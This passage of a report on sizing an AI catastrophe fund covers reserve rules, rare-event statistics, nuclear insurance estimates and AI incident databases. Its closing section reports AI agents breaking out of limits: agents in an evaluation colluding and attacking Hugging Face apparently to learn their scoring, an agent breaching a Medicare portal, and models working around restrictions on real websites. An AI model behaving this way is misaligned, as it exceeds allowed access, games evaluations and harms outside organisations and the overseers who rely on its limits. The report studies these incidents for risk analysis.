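| 25 years | $40 billion | $60 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| 50 years | $80 billion | $100 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |

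With the same estimate of the risk, a 95% safety target could justify an empty fund over one year or a $100 billion fund over 50 years. Someone could therefore choose the period that gives the fund size they want.

Official figures can mislead when they cover different periods. The Earthquake Authority's chance of falling short is 0.29% in one year but about 5.6% over 20 years, even if it restores its full capacity every year. The Authority also administers California's wildfire fund, and told the state that a 75% chance of that fund lasting 20 years would cost about $36 billion, according to Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026). The remaining 25% chance of failure is equivalent to about 1.4% a year, or once in 70 years, a much looser standard than the Authority applies to earthquakes.

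A sensible horizon is the time a fund needs to refill after a disaster. One year can suit an ordinary insurer, which can ask shareholders for more capital or raise its premiums after a bad year. A fund of AI developers would be asking its members for money just after a disaster that had probably hurt the whole industry. In the example, a balance of $20 billion meets the 99.5% standard for periods of up to about two and a half years. To refill the fund in that time, members would have to pay $8 billion a year, ten times the fair levy.

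Banks take longer to refill their fund. US law normally gives the FDIC eight years to restore its ratio to 1.35% after it falls below that level, and in the simulation a steady 8.47-cent levy took exactly eight years to do so after the 1980s crisis. Under the standard, the example fund would need $40 billion with an eight-year refill and $80 billion with the 25-year refill at the fair levy.

### A share of what is covered

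The euro area's bank rescue fund has a simpler rule. The Single Resolution Board, which manages the failure of large European banks, must keep its Single Resolution Fund at 1% or more of covered deposits in the 21 Banking Union countries. The fund met this target with over €81 billion at the end of 2025, so the Board expects banks to pay nothing in 2026, for the third year in a row.

A share rule is easy to check and grows with the activity it covers. If deposits double, so does the target, and no one has to re-estimate a probability. But the percentage alone does not show how safe the fund is. Europe's 1% and America's 2% are not directly comparable because the funds serve different purposes. The European fund helps to wind down or restructure failing banks, while separate national schemes repay their depositors.

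The FDIC also states its target as a share of deposits, but it got the 2% figure from the simulation. An AI fund could likewise set its first target by some other method, then use a share to keep it up to date.

### Which rule could an AI fund use?

A simulation would be of little use for AI, because no AI disaster has come near the scale of the running example, and even an empty fund would have covered every such event so far. A simulation can also mislead after a quiet period, as banking shows. The FDIC's actual fund stayed solvent from 1950 to 1980 on about half the original levy, so a simulation run in 1980 would have shown that the lower levy was enough, just before the failures that exhausted the fund.

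The more recent record has the same problem. Felton reports that bank failures cost the fund an average of about $172 million a year from 2016 to 2022. Five failures in 2023 cost it $18.8 billion, more than a century of losses at the earlier rate.

The FDIC based its original levy on an analysis of banks that had closed between 1865 and 1934, and frontier AI has no comparable record to study. The 8.33 cents the FDIC charged is very close to the 8.47 cents that its simulation produced 75 years later. Agency officials in 1935 thought the rate was probably too low, but accepted it so that banks could rebuild their capital.

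A rule that sets a fund's size as a share of some quantity needs a quantity that everyone agrees on. Deposit insurance can use insured deposits, which banks report in dollars and which are also the most that the fund could owe. No measure of AI activity provides both an agreed unit and a limit on losses. If a fund counted model-years, a small customer-service model would weigh as much as one that can run cyberattacks. If it counted tokens, the units of text that models process, a million tokens of poetry would weigh as much as a million spent controlling a power grid. Neither count limits what a disaster could cost.

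An AI incident fund could cap its payouts and set its reserve as a percentage of the total it has promised. Suppose it promised up to $20 billion for a disaster caused by any of five developers, or $100 billion in all. A 1% reserve would be $1 billion, a twentieth of the maximum payout for one disaster. Small percentages work for deposit insurance because the US fund covers more than 4,200 banks, and most of them never fail. With only five developers, a single disaster could require the fund to pay a fifth of everything it has promised.

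A probability rule needs estimates of how often incidents occur and how severe they are. Experts can supply both, at least roughly, without a loss history or an agreed measure of activity. That makes it the most practical of the rules for AI, but the target depends heavily on estimates that may be badly wrong. For example, a fund that must have a 99.5% chance of covering its losses over ten years needs $20 billion if a $20 billion event occurs on average once in 100 years, but $80 billion if one occurs once in 10 years.

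A short horizon can also leave a rare disaster out of the calculation. Suppose experts expected the event once in 250 years. Its chance in any one year would be 0.4%, below the 0.5% that a Solvency II standard allows, so a fund held to that standard over one year would not need any money for it. Over ten years, the same standard would require the full $20 billion.

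## How can a recurrence interval be estimated from few events or none?

A fund that bases its target on probability must estimate how often disasters happen, even before the first one. A record without disasters provides some evidence of their frequency, but less than people tend to assume.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose frontier AI has run for three years without a covered event. That record is consistent with a frequency of zero and with much higher ones. If covered events occur at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of none in t years is exp(−λt). Three years without an event would therefore have a 74% chance if events came once in 10 years on average, and a 97% chance if they came once in 100 years. Both chances are high, so the record hardly helps to choose between the two rates.

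It can only rule out frequencies so high that three clean years would have been a fluke. Statisticians usually call an outcome a fluke when it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting exp(−λt) equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives λt = 2.996, so

highest plausible frequency ≈ 3/t

If no events occur in t years, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the event rate at about 3/t per year. Three years without an event therefore rule out only disasters that happen more often than about once a year. A fund would need 75 years without an event to rule out anything more frequent than one in 25 years, and 300 to rule out anything more frequent than one in 100.

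The limit means that if the true frequency were one event a year, only 5% of three-year periods would have no events. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the true frequency is below one a year.

Measuring exposure in smaller units does not help much. If 50 models ran throughout the three years, the record covers 150 model-years, and the rule gives a limit of one event per 50 model-years. With 50 models in service, that limit is still one event a year.

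A cruder method is to assume that the first event is about to happen and divide one by the length of the record. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, calls this the "naive actuarial" approach and warns that the result is not a true upper limit. He calculates that even if nuclear reactors had a serious accident once in 300 reactor-years on average, 500 reactor-years would pass without one 19% of the time.

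### Adding a prior

To set a levy, a fund needs a best estimate of how often incidents occur, not just an upper limit. Dividing zero events by three years gives an estimate of zero. Bayesian statistics avoids this by starting with a *prior*, a judgment of how likely each frequency is before looking at the record, and then updating it with the record.

For events that follow a Poisson process, the convenient prior is the *gamma distribution*. It has two settings, a and b, which act like an imaginary earlier record of a events in b years. When the fund observes k real events in t real years, it adds the two records together:

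average estimate of λ = (a + k) ÷ (b + t)

One common choice is the *Jeffreys prior*, which people use when they want the prior to influence the estimate as little as possible. It sets a to 0.5 and b to 0, as if half an event had happened in no time. After three years without an event, the average estimate is 0.5 ÷ 3 events per year, or one event in six years. The 0.5 comes entirely from the prior, because no events were observed.

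The average also hides a huge range. With the Jeffreys prior, there is a 95% chance that the recurrence interval lies between about 1.2 years and 6,000 years. Other reasonable priors give very different averages:

| Prior, as an imaginary record | After 3 clean years | After 30 clean years | After an event in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 0 years (every frequency equally likely) | One in 3 years | One in 30 | One in 2 |
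| 0.5 events in 0 years (Jeffreys) | One in 6 | One in 60 | One in 2.7 |
| 0.5 events in 12.5 years | One in 31 | One in 85 | One in 11 |
| 1 event in 100 years | One in 103 | One in 130 | One in 52 |

After three years without an event, the highest estimate in the table is 34 times the lowest. The fair levy for a $20 billion event ranges from $194 million to $6.7 billion a year, depending on the prior. After 30 years without an event, the estimates differ by a factor of about four, but a fund that starts now cannot wait that long. Its first levy will mostly reflect its designers' prior, so they should state that prior openly and let others challenge it.

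### Why uncertainty costs money

It is tempting to deal with an uncertain frequency by picking a figure in the middle. That makes the fund too small.

Suppose the designers think that covered events come either once in 10 years or once in 100, and that each is equally likely. Expected claims depend on the average frequency, which is 0.055 events a year, or one event in about 18 years, so the fair levy is $1.1 billion a year. The higher frequency contributes 91% of that sum, even though it has only an even chance of being right. Averaging the two intervals instead would give 55 years and a levy of $364 million a year, about a third of the fair amount.

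The fund also needs a larger balance than it would if events were known to occur once in 18 years on average. With that known frequency, the chance of three or more events in ten years is 1.8%. With two possible frequencies, the chance is 4%, because the higher one makes several disasters close together more likely. To have a 99.5% chance of lasting ten years, before counting levies, the fund would need $80 billion instead of $60 billion.

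Suppose an event then happens in the first year. That is about nine times more likely if disasters come once in 10 years than if they come once in 100, so the designers should now put the chance of the shorter interval at 90%. Their estimate rises to one event in 11 years and the fair levy to $1.8 billion. They would learn that the fund should have been charging more just when it had spent its money. If the first three years instead passed without an event, the estimate would only move from one in 18 years to one in 20.

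### How well did the nuclear industry guess?

In the 1970s, before nuclear power had much of a record, engineers and insurers both estimated the risk of a serious accident. Analysts can now check those estimates against decades of experience, measured in reactor-years. One hundred reactors running for a year add up to 100 reactor-years.

The best-known calculation is in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called the Rasmussen report. By then, American reactors of the type it studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats and melts. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only frequencies above one in 67 reactor-years.

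Rasmussen's team, with 60 people and about $4 million, tried to get a better estimate by analysing how a reactor could fail. They drew *event trees*, which start from a failure such as a burst pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or does not. They then used *fault trees* to work out how likely each system was to fail, based on known failure rates for pumps, valves and human operators. Combining all the paths gave an estimated frequency of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and the team thought the true frequency could be five times higher or lower. Wood points out that the method's basic weakness is that nobody can be sure of having listed every path to an accident, and each omission makes the estimated frequency too low.

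Insurers had published no estimate, but their prices implied a far higher figure. Herbert Denenberg, then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, worked it out at a 1973 licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. For the top layers of cover, insurers charged $1,000 a year per million dollars, and expenses took 42% of that. The remaining $580 would pay for a million-dollar loss once in about 1,700 reactor-years.

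In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, after American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years. Wood calculates that, on Rasmussen's figures, an accident with that much damage to outsiders should happen once in 33,000 reactor-years, so the chance of seeing one by then was 1.5%. The 1973 premiums implied one accident of that cost in about 1,060 reactor-years, roughly twice the 500 that had passed.

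An estimate of one major accident in 400 reactor-years appears in the debate about AI insurance. Paul Chernick and colleagues derived it from the premiums for several kinds of nuclear cover in 1981, when they designed an insurance pool for the NRC to cover the cost of dismantling a reactor after an accident. For property insurance, a plant paid $1 million to $1.75 million a year for $300 million of cover. They subtracted 30% for expenses, counted the 75% of losses that came from the largest accidents, and divided by $300 million, which gave a yearly chance between one in 571 and one in 327. After adjusting for investment income and refunds across the different policies, they settled on about one in 400, with extremes of one in 200 and one in 750.

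*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* presents nuclear insurance premiums as evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe accurately in advance. But Chernick and colleagues used premiums from 1981, when insurers had already paid for Three Mile Island, the only such accident in 517 reactor-years of American light-water reactor operation, so their estimate of one in 400 is hardly a forecast. Denenberg's 1973 figure is a fairer test because it predates the accident. However, the general manager of the nuclear insurance pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, so the price may have been a minimum charge rather than an estimate of risk.

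Trout also cites a 1992 NRC review, Taylor's *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, as showing that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth than Rasmussen's, but the review does not compare the two. It tracks an index of near misses at American plants and reports that the index fell after the 1970s. Taylor's staff trusted this trend but warned of "large uncertainties" in the absolute level, which is needed to tell which figure was closer.

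Counts of actual accidents give better evidence. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the physicist Thomas Cochran counted a dozen accidents with core damage worldwide since 1957, a rate about eight times the NRC's safety goal, according to a *New York Times* story excerpted in the University of Chicago's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns via NY Times* (2011). The goal is one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, so his count implies about one per 1,250. The NRC maintained that all American reactors met the goal, but it relied on calculated failure rates rather than experience, according to a longer copy of the story in FullerTreacyMoney's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns*.

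Other estimates are lower. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts 10 core-damage events in over 19,000 reactor-years to the end of 2021, and argues that the present risk is well below that average. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years, with a 95% range extending up to one in 1,442. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, where a calculated rate of one in 10,000 would predict about one.

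| Source | Evidence | One accident per |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, 1975 | Event and fault trees | 20,000 reactor-years |
| Wood, citing Denenberg | 1973 insurance premiums | 1,700 |
| NRC, 1981 | 1981 insurance premiums | 400 |
| University of Chicago, on Cochran | 12 core-damage accidents worldwide | about 1,250 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 core-damage events worldwide | 1,900 |
| Rose and Sweeting | Core melts worldwide | 3,704 |

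Whether the 1981 premiums or Rasmussen came closer to the true frequency depends on how many core melts are counted. If Cochran's count is right, the frequency implied by the premiums was about three times too high and Rasmussen's estimate was sixteen times too low. If Rose and Sweeting's count is right, the premiums' figure was nine times too high and Rasmussen's was five times too low, so Rasmussen was closer. The figure from the 1973 premiums fits best overall, within a factor of about two of all three counts. However, insurers priced only American reactors, which have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. On the American record alone, even the 1973 premiums look too high.

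For an AI fund, the direction of the errors probably matters more than which estimate was closer. The engineers' estimate of accident frequency was too low by every count in the table. A fund based on it would have been sized for an accident generations away, but one happened within four years. Insurers who guessed too high collected too much money, but they could return some of it.

The counts differ partly because they define an accident differently. Cochran treated the three meltdowns at Fukushima as separate accidents, whereas Visualizing Energy treats them as one event, which accounts for the whole gap between 12 and 10. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no public list, so Rose and Sweeting relied on data from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*,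 had to build their own list from published literature and attribute much of the uncertainty to the fuzzy definition of an accident. An AI fund could have the same problem with its own history unless its rules specify from the start whether one faulty model that harms 50 companies counts as one covered event or 50.

Even one research team can arrive at quite different estimates. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, which means a recurrence interval of 72 years if events follow a Poisson process. Their separate article, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, gives 60 to 150 years as the period for a 50% chance, or an interval of 87 to 216 years.

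### Learning from near misses

Disasters are rare, but near misses may be common enough to count. If a near miss has some chance of turning into a covered event, then

frequency of covered events = frequency of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a covered event

Suppose an industry has 20 near misses a year and one in 500 would normally become a disaster. The frequency is 0.04 disasters a year, or one every 25 years. The industry can estimate this after a year or two, even if it has had no disasters.

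The NRC built a programme on this idea after a committee that reviewed the Rasmussen report recommended making more use of operating experience. Oak Ridge National Laboratory went through incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and picked out 169 events that could have led to severe core damage. For each one, analysts drew an event tree of what might have happened next and estimated the chance that it would have ended in core damage.

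The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes what analysts do if inspectors discover that an emergency cooling pump has been broken for six months. The analysts set the pump's chance of working to zero and recalculate the risk of core damage. The increase measures how serious the fault was.

Taylor's index is the sum of these chances divided by the reactor-years. A few events account for most of it. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant makes up 93% of the 1975 total, and a loss of cooling water at Rancho Seco makes up 86% of the 1978 total. Taylor attributes much of the later decline to changes that regulators required after Three Mile Island. Better backup water supplies, for instance, made one important cooling system between 5 and 100 times more reliable. An estimate based on near misses from before such repairs therefore overstates the risk afterwards.

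The method's weak point is the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster, which nobody can observe directly. With 20 near misses in a year, random variation makes the count uncertain by only about 22%. But changing the assumed chance from one in 500 to one in 50 shortens the recurrence interval from 25 years to two and a half, and changing it to one in 5,000 lengthens the interval to 250 years.

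Estimates of how often a rare event occurs can differ widely. In 1982 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, argued that the Oak Ridge study had overstated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of 30, according to an internal NRC letter (1983). Its reviewers assumed that repairs made since Three Mile Island would work, and they counted reactor-years up to 1982 but left out the near misses from those later years. Both choices lower the estimate, and the second is hard to defend. The reviewers also objected that Oak Ridge's event trees did not match the plants' actual equipment, which is a more serious criticism.

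In the 1990s, Vicki Bier, a risk analyst at the University of Wisconsin, studied the statistics of estimating accident rates from near misses. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so estimates based on them vary less from year to year. But these estimates rely on an assumption about how near misses relate to accidents, and more data on near misses will not correct an error in that assumption. If the error makes an estimate wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate will be as wrong after 2,000 near misses as after 20.

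Analysts can narrow the error by splitting the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimating the chance of each from its own record. Suppose that of 1,000 serious faults, 100 get past the first safeguard and 10 of those get past the second. If one safeguard remains, analysts have to guess only its failure rate. Nuclear analysts can use this method because pumps and valves have known failure rates. AI developers have no similar record for a monitoring system or a human reviewer. A capable AI agent that defeats one safeguard may well be able to defeat the next, which would make the steps depend on each other.

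### Asking experts

When records and near misses leave the estimate this uncertain, it has to rely partly on judgement. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) showed how to make that judgement explicit for core melts. They began with the operating record, including near misses, and then used Bayes' theorem to add the Rasmussen figure as if it were one expert's opinion. They also modelled how much to trust that expert, taking account of his critics.

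A fund could treat forecasts of AI disasters the same way, and the weight it gives a forecast would determine how much later events change the estimate. Suppose an expert says that covered events come once in 100 years. If the designers give this opinion the weight of 25 years of observation, it counts as a quarter of an event in 25 years. An event in the fourth year would then move the estimate to one in 23 years. If they give it the weight of 200 years, the same event moves the estimate only to one in 68.

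Experts who will pay the levy have a reason to give low estimates. Trout's 2024 indemnity scheme, which would base developers' fees on estimates from experts and the developers themselves, includes a survey designed to overcome this. Officials would ask each respondent how likely a particular disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, and would score the answers with the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

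Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method pays people whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents say that the yearly chance of a disaster exceeds 1%, but the group predicted, on average, that only 25% would say so. Those respondents each score ln(40 ÷ 25), or 0.47. The other 60% say the chance is 1% or less. The group predicted 75% would say this, so they each score ln(60 ÷ 75), or −0.22. People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so if most others answer honestly, each person can expect the highest score from an honest answer.

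Officials never need to know the true frequency, so the method suits a risk with no record. But Trout recognises that a developer could lose more from a higher fee than it would gain from the score. He suggests raising the payments or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Each developer would then have a reason to report high risks for its rivals, so he would also have independent experts make up most of the respondents and impose heavy fines for collusion. He notes that the method needs more empirical testing. Its larger limitation is that it rewards honest opinions even when the experts are all wrong.

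Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was about 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, those answers imply one such event in about 600 years and one in about 3,600 years, respectively. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

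In a 2025 study by the same institute, experts estimated the yearly risk of a more limited disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, or one in 333 years, and it rose to 1.5%, or one in 67 years, if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a difficult laboratory test. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model had already done so. Their risk estimates may have been sound, but a fund that used their timetable would have charged too little from the start.

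The levy also depends on how the fund combines the experts' answers. Suppose five equally credible experts give intervals of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 years. The median is 100 years, but the average frequency is one in 34 years, so a levy based on the median would be about a third of the fair one. The most pessimistic expert supplies two-thirds of that average and so largely sets any levy based on it. But the median ignores the possibility that catastrophes are frequent, which the reserve exists to cover. The average is the right starting point if the designers find all five experts credible, and its dependence on the most pessimistic forecast gives them good reason to examine that forecast with particular care.

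### Disasters that leave no observers

A record with no disasters is least reliable for estimating how often the very worst ones occur. People can only look back on a history they survived, so disasters that kill everyone never appear in anyone's records. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom describe this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010).

Suppose that 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a certain disaster in a given century, and that the disaster kills everyone nine times out of ten. At the end of the century, 500 planets have had no disaster, 50 have survived one, and 450 have nobody left. Only 9% of the 550 planets that still have people have a disaster on record. People estimating the risk from those records would get 9% a century, when it was 50%.

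The size of the bias depends on how many people would survive the disaster. Almost everyone would survive a $20 billion cyberattack, so the bias is negligible for a covered event of that kind, and years without one are weak evidence of safety. For an extinction, philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety, since nobody could have observed the alternative. The levy for a pooled reserve can be set without settling that question, because an extinction would leave no one to compensate.

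## What does the record of AI incidents say about frequency?

Journalists, companies and volunteer editors have recorded thousands of AI incidents, from invented legal citations to a break-in at another company's servers. A fund could use that record to estimate how often it will have to pay, but it must first decide which incidents it would have paid for.

### Where to draw the line

Two recent bills set similar thresholds for a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would make developers liable for harm that kills 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion of property damage. They would be liable even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

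Anthropic has proposed a federal bill with a threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The bill covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. It would let the government block a dangerous model, while the institute's bill would let victims sue. Neither bill would create a fund, but a fund could adopt either definition, and the choice would change how many incidents qualify.

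At least two losses connected with AI have passed $1 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a copyright case, and thieves who hijacked an AI tool stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026.

| Definition of a covered event | Copyright settlement | Binance theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss above $1 billion connected with AI | Counts | Counts | 2 |
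| Anthropic's bill | Does not count | Counts if the AI tool's part in the attack is enough | 0 or 1 |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Probably does not count | Counts if a court finds that a frontier model caused the loss and treats theft as damage to property | 0 or 1 |
| Any loss above $20 billion | Does not count | Does not count | 0 |

The number of events falls quickly as the cost threshold rises. In the heavy-tailed example used earlier, 35% of the events that reach a given cost also reach twice that cost. If that pattern held from $1 billion upwards, about one in 90 events above $1 billion would reach $20 billion.

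The institute's bill also adds up deaths and injuries over any 12 months in which one developer's models are running. If a developer's chatbots contribute to an average of 80 separate deaths a year, the chance of reaching 100 in a calendar year is about 2%. If use of the chatbots grows by half and the average rises to 120, the chance is 97%. A fund with this rule could go from almost no covered events to one nearly every year, and the usual model of rare, separate disasters would not describe its claims.

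### One event or none?

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism described in November 2026, found months of preparation that included sham job interviews as well as the hijacking of the AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

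A fund that pays whenever an AI system plays any part in a loss would count this theft as one event. A fund that pays only for losses that would not have happened without AI would have to establish whether the thieves had another way in, which may be impossible. A fund that covers only harm done by AI systems acting against their users' wishes might not count the theft at all, because people planned and directed it.

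Insurers also have difficulty deciding which losses count as AI-related. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises policyholders to look closely at the wording that connects a claim with AI, since it can determine whether an exclusion applies. The Future of Life Institute's bill requires that an AI model caused the harm, but leaves the courts to decide whether it did. The bill also stops developers from arguing in their defence that the model acted autonomously.

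Whether the theft counts as a covered event matters a great deal to a fund with so short a record. Frontier AI has been in wide use for about four years, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Under the Jeffreys prior, four years without a covered event imply one every eight years, while counting the theft implies one every 2.7 years. Under a prior of one event in 100 years, counting the theft shortens the interval from 104 years to 52. For events of a given cost, a ruling on causation that counts the theft would therefore double or triple the fair levy.

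Failures to prevent harm are harder still to attribute. One entry in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, concerns Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people. If failing to warn people counts as harming them, this entry alone could far exceed any proposed death threshold. A fund for frontier developers would probably exclude it, because an earthquake detector is not a general-purpose model.

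Responsibility can also be split between companies. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* points out that a developer, a testing contractor and a customer may each control part of the same system. A pooled reserve avoids some of this trouble, since it pays whichever member was at fault. It would still need a rule for cases where much of the fault lay with a company that had never paid in.

### What the databases count

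The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual count stayed below 100 until 2022. Human editors check each submission, and the database includes near misses.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers more because it automatically scans news in several languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, and by September the monitor held about 17,000 incidents and hazards. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, and the category is broad. Eight of the 16 entries listed for the first half of September 2026 were hazards, including a bank chief's warning about job losses and an argument about whether AI might one day crash the price of Bitcoin.

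Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why such totals are poor measures of risk. A count of incidents mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

A rising total of recorded incidents may mean that AI is more dangerous, that more people use it, or that more journalists write about it. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

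One database entry does not always represent one event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some entries summarised harm to many users. A single September entry in the OECD's monitor combines two unrelated events, a break-in by OpenAI's agents and a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, treats its totals as counts of reports rather than events, because databases may list related events separately.

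Sizing a reserve also requires data on what incidents cost, which the databases seldom record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that listed companies had disclosed to American regulators. The study could not determine whether an incident missing from a company's filings had cost nothing or had a cost that the company withheld.

Lawsuits are better documented, but counts vary by source. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, cites more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Trout and colleagues searched a university database of 411 separate cases and found 173 from 2023 to 2025 that involved generative or frontier AI.

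RAND compared AI incidents with American lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. The incidents mainly involved misinformation, while the lawsuits mainly concerned intellectual property. Neither is much like a power grid failure, so a fund cannot treat growth in either as growth in the risk it covers. RAND also identified five ways AI could cause losses across many kinds of insurance at once, but this list does not show how often such losses have occurred.

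Insurance claims might eventually provide better figures, since insurers record what they pay, but an insurer's paid claims will omit the losses it excludes. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law.

### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues tried to separate how dangerous AI is from how widely it is used by dividing an index of incidents by an index of use, as road safety analysts divide deaths by miles driven. Their incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two sets of disclosures, from OpenAI and Anthropic, about content reports and banned accounts. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on AI models, which gets double weight. They set most series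 to 1 in 2023 and followed them to 2025.

Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and use by roughly 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues tested this result by leaving out one or two data series at a time, and incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the public database and the lawsuits, and most of the company data that remained did not go back to 2023.

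Their narrower comparisons show how much the size of the fall depends on the data:

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Incidents per unit of use, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full index, 2023–2025 | 3.8-fold | 19.3-fold | 20% |
| Public incidents and business spending, 2023–2025 | About 2-fold | 25-fold | 9% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | About 3-fold | 25-fold | 12% |
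| OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 88% |

Only the last row compares incidents and use at the same company, and it shows a much smaller fall. It covers a single year, and OpenAI may have found more violations because it was looking harder. Still, the full index fell by an average of more than half per year, so most of its decline may come from comparing incidents of one kind with use of another kind.

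Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the index. Three yearly data points cannot formally establish a trend. The incident series mix actual harm, misuse that a company stopped and unproven accusations. Reasoning models inflate the token count because they process far more text for each answer. Companies also have reasons to hide failures, and the group suspects that underreporting outweighs the effect of growing press attention. But underreporting could explain the whole decline only if the share of incidents that come to light had fallen about fivefold in two years. That seems unlikely, so incidents per unit of use probably did fall, by an unknown amount.

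Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, produced the index and could gain from its findings. Evidence that AI is becoming more reliable helps persuade insurers that they can cover it, and warnings about the remaining danger help sell policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some industry figures called the study's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to promote new products.

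Even a perfect index of this kind would give a fund only part of the information it needs. Each use may have become safer, but total incidents still nearly quadrupled, and a fund pays for the total. The index also doesn't measure how costs are distributed, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. A fall in everyday errors could hide a rise in rare, very expensive ones.

### The near misses of 2026

The most worrying incidents of 2026 involved AI agents that developers were testing or using themselves. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluators were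 scoring them.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

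These incidents are better evidence about catastrophe than the database totals, because an agent that escapes its restrictions and attacks an outside organisation could plausibly go on to cause one. Most recorded incidents have no plausible path to catastrophe. Of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) classifies 27 as scams, 25 as political influence campaigns, and 19 as false citations and similar errors in formal records. Only 11 concern AI agents, cybersecurity or the misuse of computer systems. A thousand more invented citations would provide almost no evidence about the chance of a $20 billion cyberattack. Before using the database to estimate that chance, a fund would have to pick out the relevant entries, as Oak Ridge's analysts did with nuclear reports.

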